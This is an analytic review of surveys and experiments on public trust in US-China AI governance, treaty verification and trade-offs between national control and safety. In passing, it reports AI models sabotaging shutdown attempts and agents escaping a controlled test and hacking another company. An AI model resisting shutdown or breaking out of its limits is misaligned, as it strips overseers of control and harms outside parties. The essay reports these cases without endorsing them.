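*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China to measure whom people trusted to lead the global governance of AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. In an agreement between the two countries, each public would have to rely on the government it trusts least.

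People who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation trusted almost everyone more, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits could therefore narrow the gap. That may be right, but the surveys show only a correlation, and people who already trust foreigners more may favour cooperation for that reason.

In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), only 13 per cent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 76 per cent did not. They trusted the European Union (43 per cent) about as much as their own country (44 per cent), so they might accept European inspectors more readily than Chinese ones. Across all 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

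People who were more worried than excited about AI generally trusted every regulator less. This could be a problem for any agreement, because the people with the most reason to want limits may be the least trusting of whoever runs them.

People in poorer countries trust China more. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covered 12 other, mostly middle-income countries, where a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. These figures suggest that Chinese leadership would put off fewer people in some of the countries that a wider agreement might include. They don't show that trust in China is rising, because the two surveys covered different countries.

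An American could believe that Beijing regulates its AI companies effectively and still expect it to break a treaty. An older poll, America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), measured trust in compliance directly. Of 2,000 registered voters, 74 per cent had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI development, 14 per cent had some trust, and 4 per cent had a great deal.

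The 74 per cent figure needs some caution. The poll dates from May 2024, more than two years before the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, and its sponsor has ties to Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The question named the Communist Party instead of China, and it followed one about the party becoming the world leader in AI. "No trust" was also the only negative answer in the results, so the figure may include people with a little trust. But the wording probably doesn't explain most of the distrust, because Pew Research Center found a similar level with a more neutral question. In the 2024 poll, 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats had no trust in the Communist Party to comply.

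Age made a much larger difference. The share with no trust was 89 per cent among baby boomers and older voters but 30 per cent among Generation Z, the youngest group. That group was small, and careless answers may have inflated its reported trust. However, Pew Research Center also found that adults under 35 trusted China more than older adults did in 19 of the 25 countries it surveyed.

### Accounts of broken and kept promises

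These surveys only measure trust, but *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger 2022) changed it experimentally. In November 2020, 4,181 people in the United States and China read that their country was considering a trade agreement. The text randomly described the partner as an ally, an adversary or the rival power, or gave no description. It also said the partner had a history of keeping or breaking its trade promises, or did not mention its history. Every version said the partner had pledged to honour the new agreement.

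Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3. When the partner was China and the text gave no history, average American support was about 1.1. When China had a history of broken promises, support fell to about −0.1, so the average respondent no longer favoured the agreement. A history of kept promises raised American support much less than broken promises lowered it. Chinese respondents showed the same pattern, though the gap between the two effects was smaller.

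Reading that China had broken its promises lowered Americans' support by about 1.2 points, the same as for an ally (from 1.6 to 0.4). The drop should have been small if they had already assumed that China breaks its promises, so even a distrusted rival may have some reputation left to lose. Americans who read nothing about China's record may have given it the benefit of the doubt because they were told it had pledged to honour this particular agreement.

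Respondents also rated how trustworthy the partner was. Schweinberger estimated that these ratings accounted for about 60 per cent of the difference in support between partners with good and bad records in the United States, and about 40 per cent in China. The estimates are rough, because people rated the partner after stating their support and may have adjusted their ratings to match. If the estimates are about right, a broken promise also lowers support for other reasons, such as a wish to punish unfair behaviour.

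A partner's bad record in one field also reduced support for cooperation in another. In a conjoint experiment within the same study, Americans chose trade agreements 58 per cent of the time when the partner had kept its trade promises and 44 per cent when it had not. The partner's record on military promises also mattered (55 against 45 per cent), as did its record on human rights (54 against 45). Among Chinese respondents, the gap was 25 points for trade promises and 11 for each of the other two. A quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could therefore reduce support for an AI agreement, even if both governments had kept every promise about AI.

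### Why people support talks with a rival they distrust

Distrust seems to reduce support for agreements on nuclear weapons much less. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) surveyed 1,000 American adults in the autumn of 2023. Earlier that year, Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Only 14 per cent of respondents opposed negotiating a replacement with Russia, and support ranged from 84 to 88 per cent across Democrats, Republicans and independents. Negotiating a nuclear treaty with China had 88 per cent support.

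Only 15 per cent of these respondents said they knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After learning what it did, 94 per cent considered it important for American security. The most common objection to new agreements was that the other side would cheat, which 39 per cent chose for an agreement with China and 29 per cent for one with Russia.

Part of the explanation is that the survey asked about negotiating. Talks commit a country to very little, so someone who expects Russia to cheat can favour them and still reject the resulting treaty. The same applies to AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* links to a poll in which 85 per cent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks, but "working with China" could mean anything from setting up a hotline to halting AI development.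 The Nuclear Threat Initiative is also a non-profit that campaigns for such cooperation.

People may also want arms control because they distrust the other side. Americans trust Britain, so they don't need a treaty to limit its warheads. The most popular reason for arms control in the Prague survey was that fewer weapons would make nuclear war less likely, which suggests that many respondents were alarmed by the prospect of having no treaty. In the earlier calculation, if having no treaty scored 20 instead of 40, the voter would support a treaty even without inspections as long as q was above about 0.14.

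A less encouraging explanation is that people have not thought about their support and distrust together, in which case their support might collapse once somebody raised the risk of cheating. Two American polls partly tested this by mentioning that risk. In *Americans on WMD Proliferation*, Kull, Ramsay and colleagues (2004) asked whether the United States should work with other nuclear powers to take some weapons off high alert. Respondents first read that supporters wanted a verifiable agreement and that opponents thought it too difficult to make sure other countries would not cheat. Even so, 82 per cent were in favour.

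The other poll, described in Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*, is a University of Maryland survey from February 2019, when the United States was about to announce its withdrawal from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Respondents read that each country had accused the other of violations. About 65 per cent found an argument for withdrawal convincing, yet 66 per cent chose to stay in the treaty and keep negotiating. At least 31 per cent (65 + 66 − 100) therefore found the argument convincing but still chose to stay.

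The trade experiment probably found a stronger reaction to broken promises than the nuclear polls did because losing a trade agreement is no disaster, while losing a nuclear treaty might be. People who fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI may react to a broken AI agreement as respondents did in the nuclear polls, while those who see AI mainly as a valuable industry may react as they did in the trade experiment. None of these studies tested whether views of AI affect reactions in this way.

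### Opening laboratories at home

Polls rarely show how much support verification adds, because they usually mention it to everyone. In the Maryland survey, for example, 82 per cent favoured extending New START, but all respondents had read that each side carried out 18 on-site inspections a year.

Kull and colleagues came closer to measuring the drawbacks of inspections. The treaty banning biological weapons has no system for inspecting laboratories, and the American government opposed adding one. It argued that inspections could endanger national security and commercial secrets without reliably catching violators. Much the same argument now applies to inspecting frontier AI companies.

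One part of the sample read only that there was some controversy over whether international inspectors should be able to examine biological laboratories in all countries, including the United States. In this group, 92 per cent said inspectors should have this right. Another group also read an argument on each side. The argument against was that inspectors could use what they saw in American laboratories to give their own countries an advantage in biotechnology and biodefence. The argument in favour was that Americans would want to check laboratories in countries such as Iran, North Korea, Russia and China. In this second group, 76 per cent supported inspections.

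The 16-point difference suggests that people had not considered the risk of opening their own country's laboratories to inspectors until someone pointed it out. The difference may understate how many people the argument against inspections put off, because the argument in favour probably won some of them back. Even after reading about the risk, three quarters of respondents accepted inspections in their own country. Some of the initial support may have come from deference to the government, since 74 per cent of the people who read no arguments wrongly believed that it favoured inspections.

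Frontier AI would be a harder case because anyone who copied a leading model's parameters would have the finished product, whereas a visitor to a biology laboratory might learn only a few useful facts. The poll also asked about "international inspectors", while Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put Chinese officials on site. More recently, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey, found that registered voters wanted the United States to work towards an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects, but supporting an agency in principle doesn't necessarily mean accepting its staff inside a particular American company.

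The risk of leaked secrets can cancel out much of the benefit of inspections. In the earlier calculation, inspections reduced the trust a voter needed from 0.43 to 0.2. Suppose the voter also thinks that leaks would take 10 points off the score of any treaty with inspections, whether or not China kept it. The trust needed then rises to (40 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 0.4. Inspections would then help this voter mainly by making China less likely to cheat.

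A new experiment could measure the benefit and the drawback separately by varying inspections in China and inspections in the United States independently, even though hardly any government would agree to only one of them. It would also tell some respondents that China had broken earlier promises and others that it had kept them. If verification offsets distrust, inspections in China should add more support among people who read about broken promises. The experiment could also vary who inspects, because respondents might react very differently to a Swiss engineer and a Chinese official.

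An experiment would need to include penalties as an attribute separate from inspections. In the AI experiment by Gallego and colleagues, people preferred some enforcement to none. But penalties deter nobody if violations stay hidden, and detecting violations through inspections achieves little without consequences.

### The case that AI cannot be verified

Inspections should reassure voters only if they would work. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that inspections wouldn't work for AI. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

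Skeptics of a treaty with China believe that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, a treaty would bind American companies through the courts, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it, so the United States would slow down and China would catch up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents.

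They also think that AI has nothing for inspectors to count. Warheads are separate objects with one purpose, but the same AI model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein without any visible change. They consider computing time, model parameters and engineering talent equally unsuited to inspections or caps. They point out that controls on chip exports already have gaps. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

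Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and the relevant expertise, while developing their own AI as fast as possible. In terms of the earlier calculation, they put q close to zero. They also rate having no treaty higher than supporters of limits do, because they expect the United States to stay ahead.

The draft by Scher and colleagues predates this article but contains an answer to its point about counting. The draft limits training runs and chips, not the uses of a finished model, so a model's versatility does not change what inspectors have to look for. Dodge and Hochberg say little about why inspectors could not count chips, and their own plan depends on tracking them. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors inside Chinese data centres should be able to count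 many of the chips there.

Smuggling is a problem for both plans, because chips that escape export controls could also end up in a secret cluster that no register lists. The draft treaty relies partly on whistleblowers, but reporting a violation would be far riskier for an engineer in China than for one in California. The point about unequal legal systems is therefore stronger than the point about counting. A treaty could partly compensate by relying on physical access and foreign intelligence, which don't depend on independent Chinese courts.

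Smetana and colleagues, writing about nuclear weapons, offer a more general reply. They advise supporters of arms control to base their case on monitoring and verification, because these are meant for countries that deeply distrust each other. On this view, evidence that China might cheat is a reason to demand stricter inspections, and a reason to reject a treaty only if adequate inspections are impossible or cost too much.

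Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and they consider it very important to control the spread of the most advanced systems. Racing ahead by keeping chips from China might delay such systems there, but it would not make American ones safer. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's advantage in chips will last only five to ten years, so a government that followed their advice might face the same choice again later, with less to offer.

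Better inspections can't make governments act on the violations they find. In their example of Versailles, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to stop it. Voters might supply some of that will, as the support for trade sanctions in Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment suggests. But cutting off trade with China would be expensive, and disrupting a Chinese data centre, which the draft AI treaty would allow as a last resort, could start a war.

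## How support changes when the agreement costs national lead or control

Even if China kept faithfully to a treaty, American companies might lose their lead, and the American government would lose some control because it could no longer change its AI policy alone. Many voters value both. Polls on these losses cover different trade-offs, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In several, most Americans choose safety over staying ahead of China, but in one survey only about a third support international coordination if it means giving up some control. All of these AI polls are American, so they don't show how people in China or Europe would weigh the same losses.

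### What happened when Fathom mentioned control

The best evidence that control matters comes from *AI Governance*, an online survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing AI. Fathom asked about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). When the question mentioned no drawbacks, 83 per cent supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 47 per cent supported international coordination to manage the slowdown, and that support fell to 34 per cent when people were told that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions. It also reports that 2,036 people took part between 29 January and 4 February 2026.

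Fathom and Axios both paraphrase these questions, so the exact wording could have made the loss of control sound larger or smaller than the paraphrase does. The first drop, from 83 to 47 per cent, followed a change in the policy itself, from a slowdown with nobody in particular in charge to one that governments coordinate. Between 47 and 34 per cent the policy stayed the same and the question added a loss of control, so only this 13-point drop bears on how losing control affects support.

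Fathom's poll does not seem to have been a survey experiment, in which separate random groups see different wordings. According to Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, respondents rated twenty principles, weighed the same principles against explicit costs, and then made either/or choices. The drop in support is too large to be sampling error. If everyone answered both versions, at least 13 per cent of the sample backed coordination and then withdrew their support, which is more than a quarter of the original supporters. But some respondents may have guessed that the added clause was supposed to change their answer, which would exaggerate the drop. Others may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of it.

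The first two rounds apparently also asked how important each principle was. Someone who gave coordination a low rating may have thought it unnecessary rather than harmful, so 34 per cent support doesn't mean that the other 66 per cent would oppose a treaty.

The either/or round is a better guide to outright opposition. Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own AI development, and they split 49 to 41. Coordination almost certainly led, though the summary doesn't show which number belongs to which option. Fathom lists coordination first and reports that Republicans were the only group to favour national control. If national control had led overall, either men or women would have favoured it too.

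Rejecting "full control" means accepting the loss of some control, yet only 34 per cent supported something close to that in the previous round. Part of the gap comes from the format, since respondents who had been lukewarm now had to choose a side or say they were unsure. The rest may come from the wording, since one question has the United States giving something up and the other has it coordinating with other countries. Opponents of a treaty would use the first description and supporters the second, so actual support could fall anywhere between the two figures.

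### When the only cost is speed

The prospect of slower innovation had much less effect in the same survey. When Fathom added that verifying AI systems might slow innovation, 86 per cent still rated trust and verification as important. After a warning that companies could face liability, 87 per cent still rated accountability as important. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found in September that 86 per cent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while only 9 per cent were opposed.

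These majorities are less impressive than they look, because most Americans do not see slower AI as much of a sacrifice. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Those who thought it too fast would probably see a delay as a benefit.

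Different starting levels of support could also explain why mentioning control reduced support more than mentioning speed did. Nearly everyone supported verification to begin with, and strongly held views are hard to shift. Coordination started at 47 per cent, presumably with many more people close to changing their minds, so almost any unpleasant clause might have lowered support by 10 points. Fathom could have checked this by swapping the clauses, asking about coordination that slows innovation and verification that gives other countries some control. Without that check, the contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that Americans are less willing to give up control than speed.

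### When the lead is at stake

In the Change Research poll that Swartz describes, most voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. Even among Republicans, more people wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, in March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters a milder version of the question, in which stricter rules would make American companies less competitive globally. A majority chose the rules then too. Swartz gives no percentages for either question, so we can't tell whether naming China made any difference.

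Other pollsters got similar results with weaker trade-offs. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which about 80 per cent preferred careful development to manage the risks and about 20 per cent preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question included a reason for each option but no drawback, so a voter could choose caution without accepting that China would get ahead. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately. About 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

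Many Americans still say that leading in AI is important, but how many say so depends heavily on the answer options a poll offers. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important.

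The two questions are nearly the same. RAND asked how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use", and Pew how important it was for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI. The main difference is the cutoff each organisation used for its headline figure. RAND's cutoff of 6 out of 10 is just above the middle of its scale, so the nearest equivalent in the Pew survey is everyone who thought leadership at least somewhat important. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists 22 per cent for "extremely", 21 for "very" and 34 for "somewhat", or 77 per cent together, which is close to RAND's 72 per cent. The gap is wider at the top of the scales, where 37 per cent chose 10 in the RAND survey but only 22 per cent chose "extremely" in Pew's. People may find it easier to pick the last number on a scale than the word "extremely",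 or enthusiasm may have faded in the 15 months between the surveys.

Many Americans also doubt that their country has a lead to lose. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Most respondents to a question about "ceding the lead" would therefore be giving up something they don't think the country has, or aren't sure it has. This could inflate support for stricter rules, or reduce it if people who believe China is ahead feel that the United States must not fall further behind. A pollster could find out which by asking who is ahead before presenting the trade-off.

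Older Americans care more about a national lead in AI, which was extremely or very important to 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over and 26 per cent of those under 30. Younger voters were also more likely to support slower development in the Fox News poll, and people under 30 were more worried about the pace in the Associated Press-NORC poll. A treaty that slowed American companies might therefore meet most resistance from older voters, who are also the most distrustful of China. But when the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours stricter oversight, asked likely voters about the growth of AI in general, 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Older Americans may fear AI more and still want their country to lead in it.

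### People who want both American leadership and shared oversight

Sargent and colleagues found a preference for multinational and public-private partnerships, and RAND reported strong support for American leadership. Both findings come from the same survey of RAND's American Life Panel in spring 2025, and the two publications share authors and figures. They therefore don't confirm each other, but they do show that the same public expressed both views.

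The wording explains much of the apparent contradiction. Respondents were asked whom they would trust to manage AI, but they weren't told that a multinational partnership would limit what the American government could do, and they could easily have imagined a partnership under American leadership. Like Fathom's first round, the question included no tradeoff.

People who were worried about China did lean towards national control. Sargent and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares each kind of manager with the answer "none of the above", holding other answers and personal characteristics constant. Each coefficient b is the change in the logarithm of the odds for one extra point on the 0-to-10 scale. To compare two kinds of manager directly, one subtracts their coefficients:

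odds ratio (multinational against US government) = exp(b_multinational − b_US)

Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI is associated with about 17 per cent lower odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government. Someone whose concern is 10 has about 60 per cent lower odds than an otherwise similar person whose concern is 5. These figures come from the coefficients on concern, −0.046 for the partnership and 0.135 for the US government, which give an odds ratio of exp(−0.181), or about 0.83, per point.

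Valuing American leadership makes much less difference. The coefficients are 0.162 and 0.231, a difference that lowers the odds by about 7 per cent per point. Sargent and colleagues don't give a margin of error for these direct comparisons, and the smaller one could well be due to chance. Still, wanting to lead and fearing a Chinese lead seem to be partly separate attitudes, with a correlation of only 0.56. Wanting the US government in charge goes mainly with fearing China.

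RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about China. RAND suggests that they value leadership because they see opportunities in the technology. This fits with Fathom's finding that the heaviest users of AI were the most willing to trade governance for speed. If RAND is right, part of the demand for national leadership is a demand for better AI, and a treaty might lose less support among these people if it let them keep using existing AI products.

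### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a policy can depend on the alternative it is compared with. In June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs drawn from three approaches: a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research shows that they would be safe, mandatory safety and security standards (which the poll called "guardrails"), and no regulation of AI developers.

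| Pair offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% |

The ban is the closest option in the poll to a halt on frontier AI, and its description was almost identical in both pairs. It won 63 per cent against no regulation and 21 per cent against guardrails. Both results are consistent with the public ranking guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Advocates and opponents of a halt could each quote the figure that suits them and leave out the alternative voters were offered.

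A treaty for an international halt might likewise be more popular than an uncontrolled race and still lose badly if senators can offer domestic safety standards instead. The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for some of its wording comparisons, but its *AI Toplines* (2026) does not show a split for these three pairs, so the same people probably answered all of them.

Support for keeping the national lead depended on the alternative offered. In one question, 71 per cent preferred keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. Another question's introduction gave staying ahead of foreign competitors as a reason to help companies innovate quickly. Only 19 per cent chose that approach, while 69 per cent chose a safety review of advanced models. At least 40 per cent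 of voters (71 + 69 − 100) must have chosen both strategic advantage and the safety review.

These voters may see no conflict, because a country can keep its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by speeding up its own companies. In the same poll, 64 per cent supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries such as China and Russia. Change Research's 2025 poll also found majority support for slowing China's AI development. Much of the public seems to treat protecting the lead and regulating AI at home as separate issues, although politicians often argue that protecting the lead requires light regulation.

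### Speed, lead and authority

The poll results are more consistent when sorted by what respondents would have to give up. The next table sorts them this way and shows who funded each poll.

| Poll | Who paid | What the question put at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The university | Speed | 86% for independent safety standards |
| Fox News | Fox News | Speed and, by implication, lead | About 80% for careful development |
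| Swartz | Change Research (no outside sponsor named) | Lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | The Pew Charitable Trusts | Nothing | 43% call leadership extremely or very important |
| RAND | RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts | Nothing | 72% rate leadership 6 or higher |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute | All three, as opponents' arguments | 55% for shared international standards |
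| Fathom | Philanthropic donors, no companies | Authority over national policy | 34% for coordination |

The Quinnipiac, Fox News and Change Research questions concern rules whose strictness the United States would decide itself and could quickly relax if China pulled too far ahead. An international agreement would take away some of that freedom. A voter can therefore consistently accept a real risk to the US lead but refuse to give another government a say in the rules. This interpretation fits the results, but the evidence for the part about authority is mostly a 13-point drop in one survey.

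The AI Policy Institute's question on international standards is a partial counterexample. Respondents read that opponents thought such agreements could constrain American AI, "give foreign governments influence over U.S. companies" and slow progress while China carried on without restrictions. Still, 55 per cent were in support, 26 per cent were opposed and 19 per cent were unsure.

This figure could be so much higher than Fathom's 34 per cent for several reasons. A country gives up less by adopting shared standards than by joining a coordinated slowdown, and the question compared the standards with existing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. The supporters' argument was about coordinating with allies, which is popular even among people who care about national strength. In research by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American technological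 competitiveness, only 19 per cent of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI independently rather than with allies. Perhaps most importantly, the question presented foreign influence as a fear held by opponents, which respondents were free to disbelieve, whereas Fathom's respondents had to accept the loss of control as part of the deal. During a real campaign, when each side disputes what the treaty would do, voters could also doubt that it would reduce national control. That would be harder to doubt after a foreign inspector had blocked an American project.

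Support for the international standards was also lower than for domestic safety tests. In the same poll, 71 per cent supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, although opponents had warned that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The involvement of other countries might explain the 16-point gap, but the questions differ in too many ways to be sure.

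The sponsors' wording could have influenced the results. For example, the AI Policy Institute's description of a safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the opposing option had no comparable list of benefits. A question that mentioned new medicines and higher wages might have produced a smaller majority. But Fox News and Quinnipiac, which don't campaign for AI regulation, also found large majorities for caution, so the sponsors' views probably affect how large the majorities are more than whether there is a majority at all.

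### Would people accept a slowdown that binds both countries?

Hardly any of these questions describe what a treaty with China would do. Quinnipiac asked what AI companies in the United States should do, and 30 per cent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban without mentioning foreign developers, and its question on shared standards described opponents who assumed that China would not take part. Fathom asked about international coordination, but in its account it names no partner and doesn't mention that others would give up control too.

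*National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) may come closest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, commissioned it in May. Among 750 Republican voters, 47 per cent strongly supported and 30 per cent somewhat supported Donald Trump negotiating the kind of agreement with China that the question described. Some may have been expressing confidence in Trump, and those who support negotiating may not support the result. Support was still high given that Republicans were the only group in Fathom's survey to prefer national control.

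Other survey answers also point towards a slowdown for both countries, although the surveys didn't ask about one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. Most also said that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. If only American companies slow down, that becomes harder the longer the slowdown lasts. If both countries slow down, the United States can in principle still develop AI faster than China. The Americans in Swartz's 2025 poll who wanted to slow China's AI and regulate their own would also get much of what they wanted.

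Because a treaty would reduce the risk to the national lead, polls that warn of Chinese dominance may understate support for mutual limits. Research on reciprocity also suggests that many people value China's participation for its own sake. But a treaty would take away more national authority than any domestic rule, so polls that find large majorities for domestic safety rules probably overstate support for a treaty. People who think China is ahead might support a treaty because it would restrain China, or oppose it because it would make China's advantage permanent.

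Pollsters have also described the control the United States would lose ("giving up some control over its own AI decisions") but not the control it would gain. Under a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would accept limits on its own decisions and gain some power over China's. Researchers could tell half of a survey's respondents that only the United States would accept outside control, and the other half that China would too. Within each half, they would randomly mention or omit the American loss of control. With 4,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves in the effect of mentioning it would be about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect whether a 13-point drop like Fathom's disappears when China gives up the same control, but not whether it shrinks by a few points.

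## Whether people respond differently when a technology is prominent and feared

The dangers of AI were prominent in the news in 2026. OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most research on AI agreements measures opinion at a single moment, so news like this could make its results outdated.

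People may respond differently to different uses of a technology, for example because armed drones frighten them more than hiring software does. They may also respond differently to the same technology once it becomes prominent. A single survey can compare uses, but studying a change in prominence requires repeated surveys or an experiment.

Prominence, or salience, is also different from fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. AI was therefore a priority for about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more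 than the 5 or 6 per cent among everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but many people clearly fear AI without thinking about it much when they vote.

### What greater prominence could do

People might demand more safety when a technology is prominent. If AI agents break into company networks, voters have a new reason to want limits on AI, and if those agents can reach any country, voters also have a reason to want the limits to be international.

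An AI incident might harden national rivalry, because it shows how powerful AI has become. A voter could conclude that the United States must get the strongest systems before China does. News about AI can also remind people of the rivalry. In Steinberg and Tan's experiments, reminders of American technology restrictions made Chinese respondents less willing to cooperate on technology.

A third possibility is that people come to support or oppose AI treaties in general, so the terms matter less. Suppose 30 per cent of voters approve of any AI treaty, 20 per cent reject every one, and the other 50 per cent look at the terms. If inspections raise approval by 20 points among those who look at the terms, the average effect across all voters is 10 points. If alarming news leads half of that group to approve of every treaty or reject every treaty, the average effect falls to 5 points. A forced choice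 between two treaties could miss this change, so researchers would need to ask whether people approve of each one.

Attention could also have the opposite effect, by making people answer more carefully. In Clayton and colleagues' studies, people made mistakes in about 13 per cent of answers, which shrank the measured effects. If people who follow the news made mistakes in only 5 per cent of answers, a measured effect of 12 points would grow to about 15, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

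### AI at work, in policing and in war

Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same people about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, so the differences in answers between these uses can't be due to different samples.

Respondents preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly for the workplace, policing and warfare, but their other preferences varied more. They had no clear preference between government and technology firms in the workplace, but favoured government in policing and warfare. They preferred international rules to national ones by a modest margin for the workplace and policing, and by a larger margin for warfare.

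Fear may explain part of the result for warfare, but the three uses differ in other ways. A country can regulate hiring software alone, but if it limits its military AI and other countries do not, it is left exposed. Lundgren and Tallberg favour this kind of explanation. It fits the finding that the preference for safety was uniform across the three uses, because that preference should have been stronger for warfare if fear were driving the answers. Frontier AI could resemble warfare in this respect if people see it as a danger that crosses borders and not mainly as a threat to their jobs.

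On average across the seven countries, people wanted international rules more for military AI than for any other use of AI. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans had no clear preference either way, which is a problem for negotiators.

The results for warfare are some evidence that people do consider the terms of rules on a frightening technology. The gap between the most and least popular packages was wider for warfare than for the workplace or policing. Respondents who knew more about AI also showed no sign of caring less about the terms. The roughly 3,300 who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred government over firms more strongly than the rest did, and had a similar preference for safety. This comparison was exploratory, however, and well-informed people differ from others in many ways.

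Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents by how they saw AI. Before the experiment, respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those on the risk side had a substantially stronger preference for safety than those on the opportunity side. The preference was also substantially stronger among people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable, and among people who expected AI to affect them badly in the area under discussion.

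Perceived risk had much less effect on whether people wanted international rules, which depended more on their willingness to give up some sovereignty. Fear seems to affect what people want rules to achieve more than who they think should make them. If so, an alarming incident could raise support for strict American safety laws but have little effect on support for a treaty.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. Fear of AI was not randomly assigned, so whatever made some respondents see AI as a risk may also have made them prefer safety. Lundgren and Tallberg also mentioned AI's risks to all respondents before showing them the proposals, so the study can't show how people answer when they don't have those risks in mind.

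### When fear of AI goes with support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found a pattern closer to the prediction about rivalry. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much they agreed that AI would cause unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters and threaten humanity's existence.

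People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, holding constant other attitudes, including how beneficial people think AI is. Perceived benefits had a much larger association, 0.45 points of support for each point on the scale.

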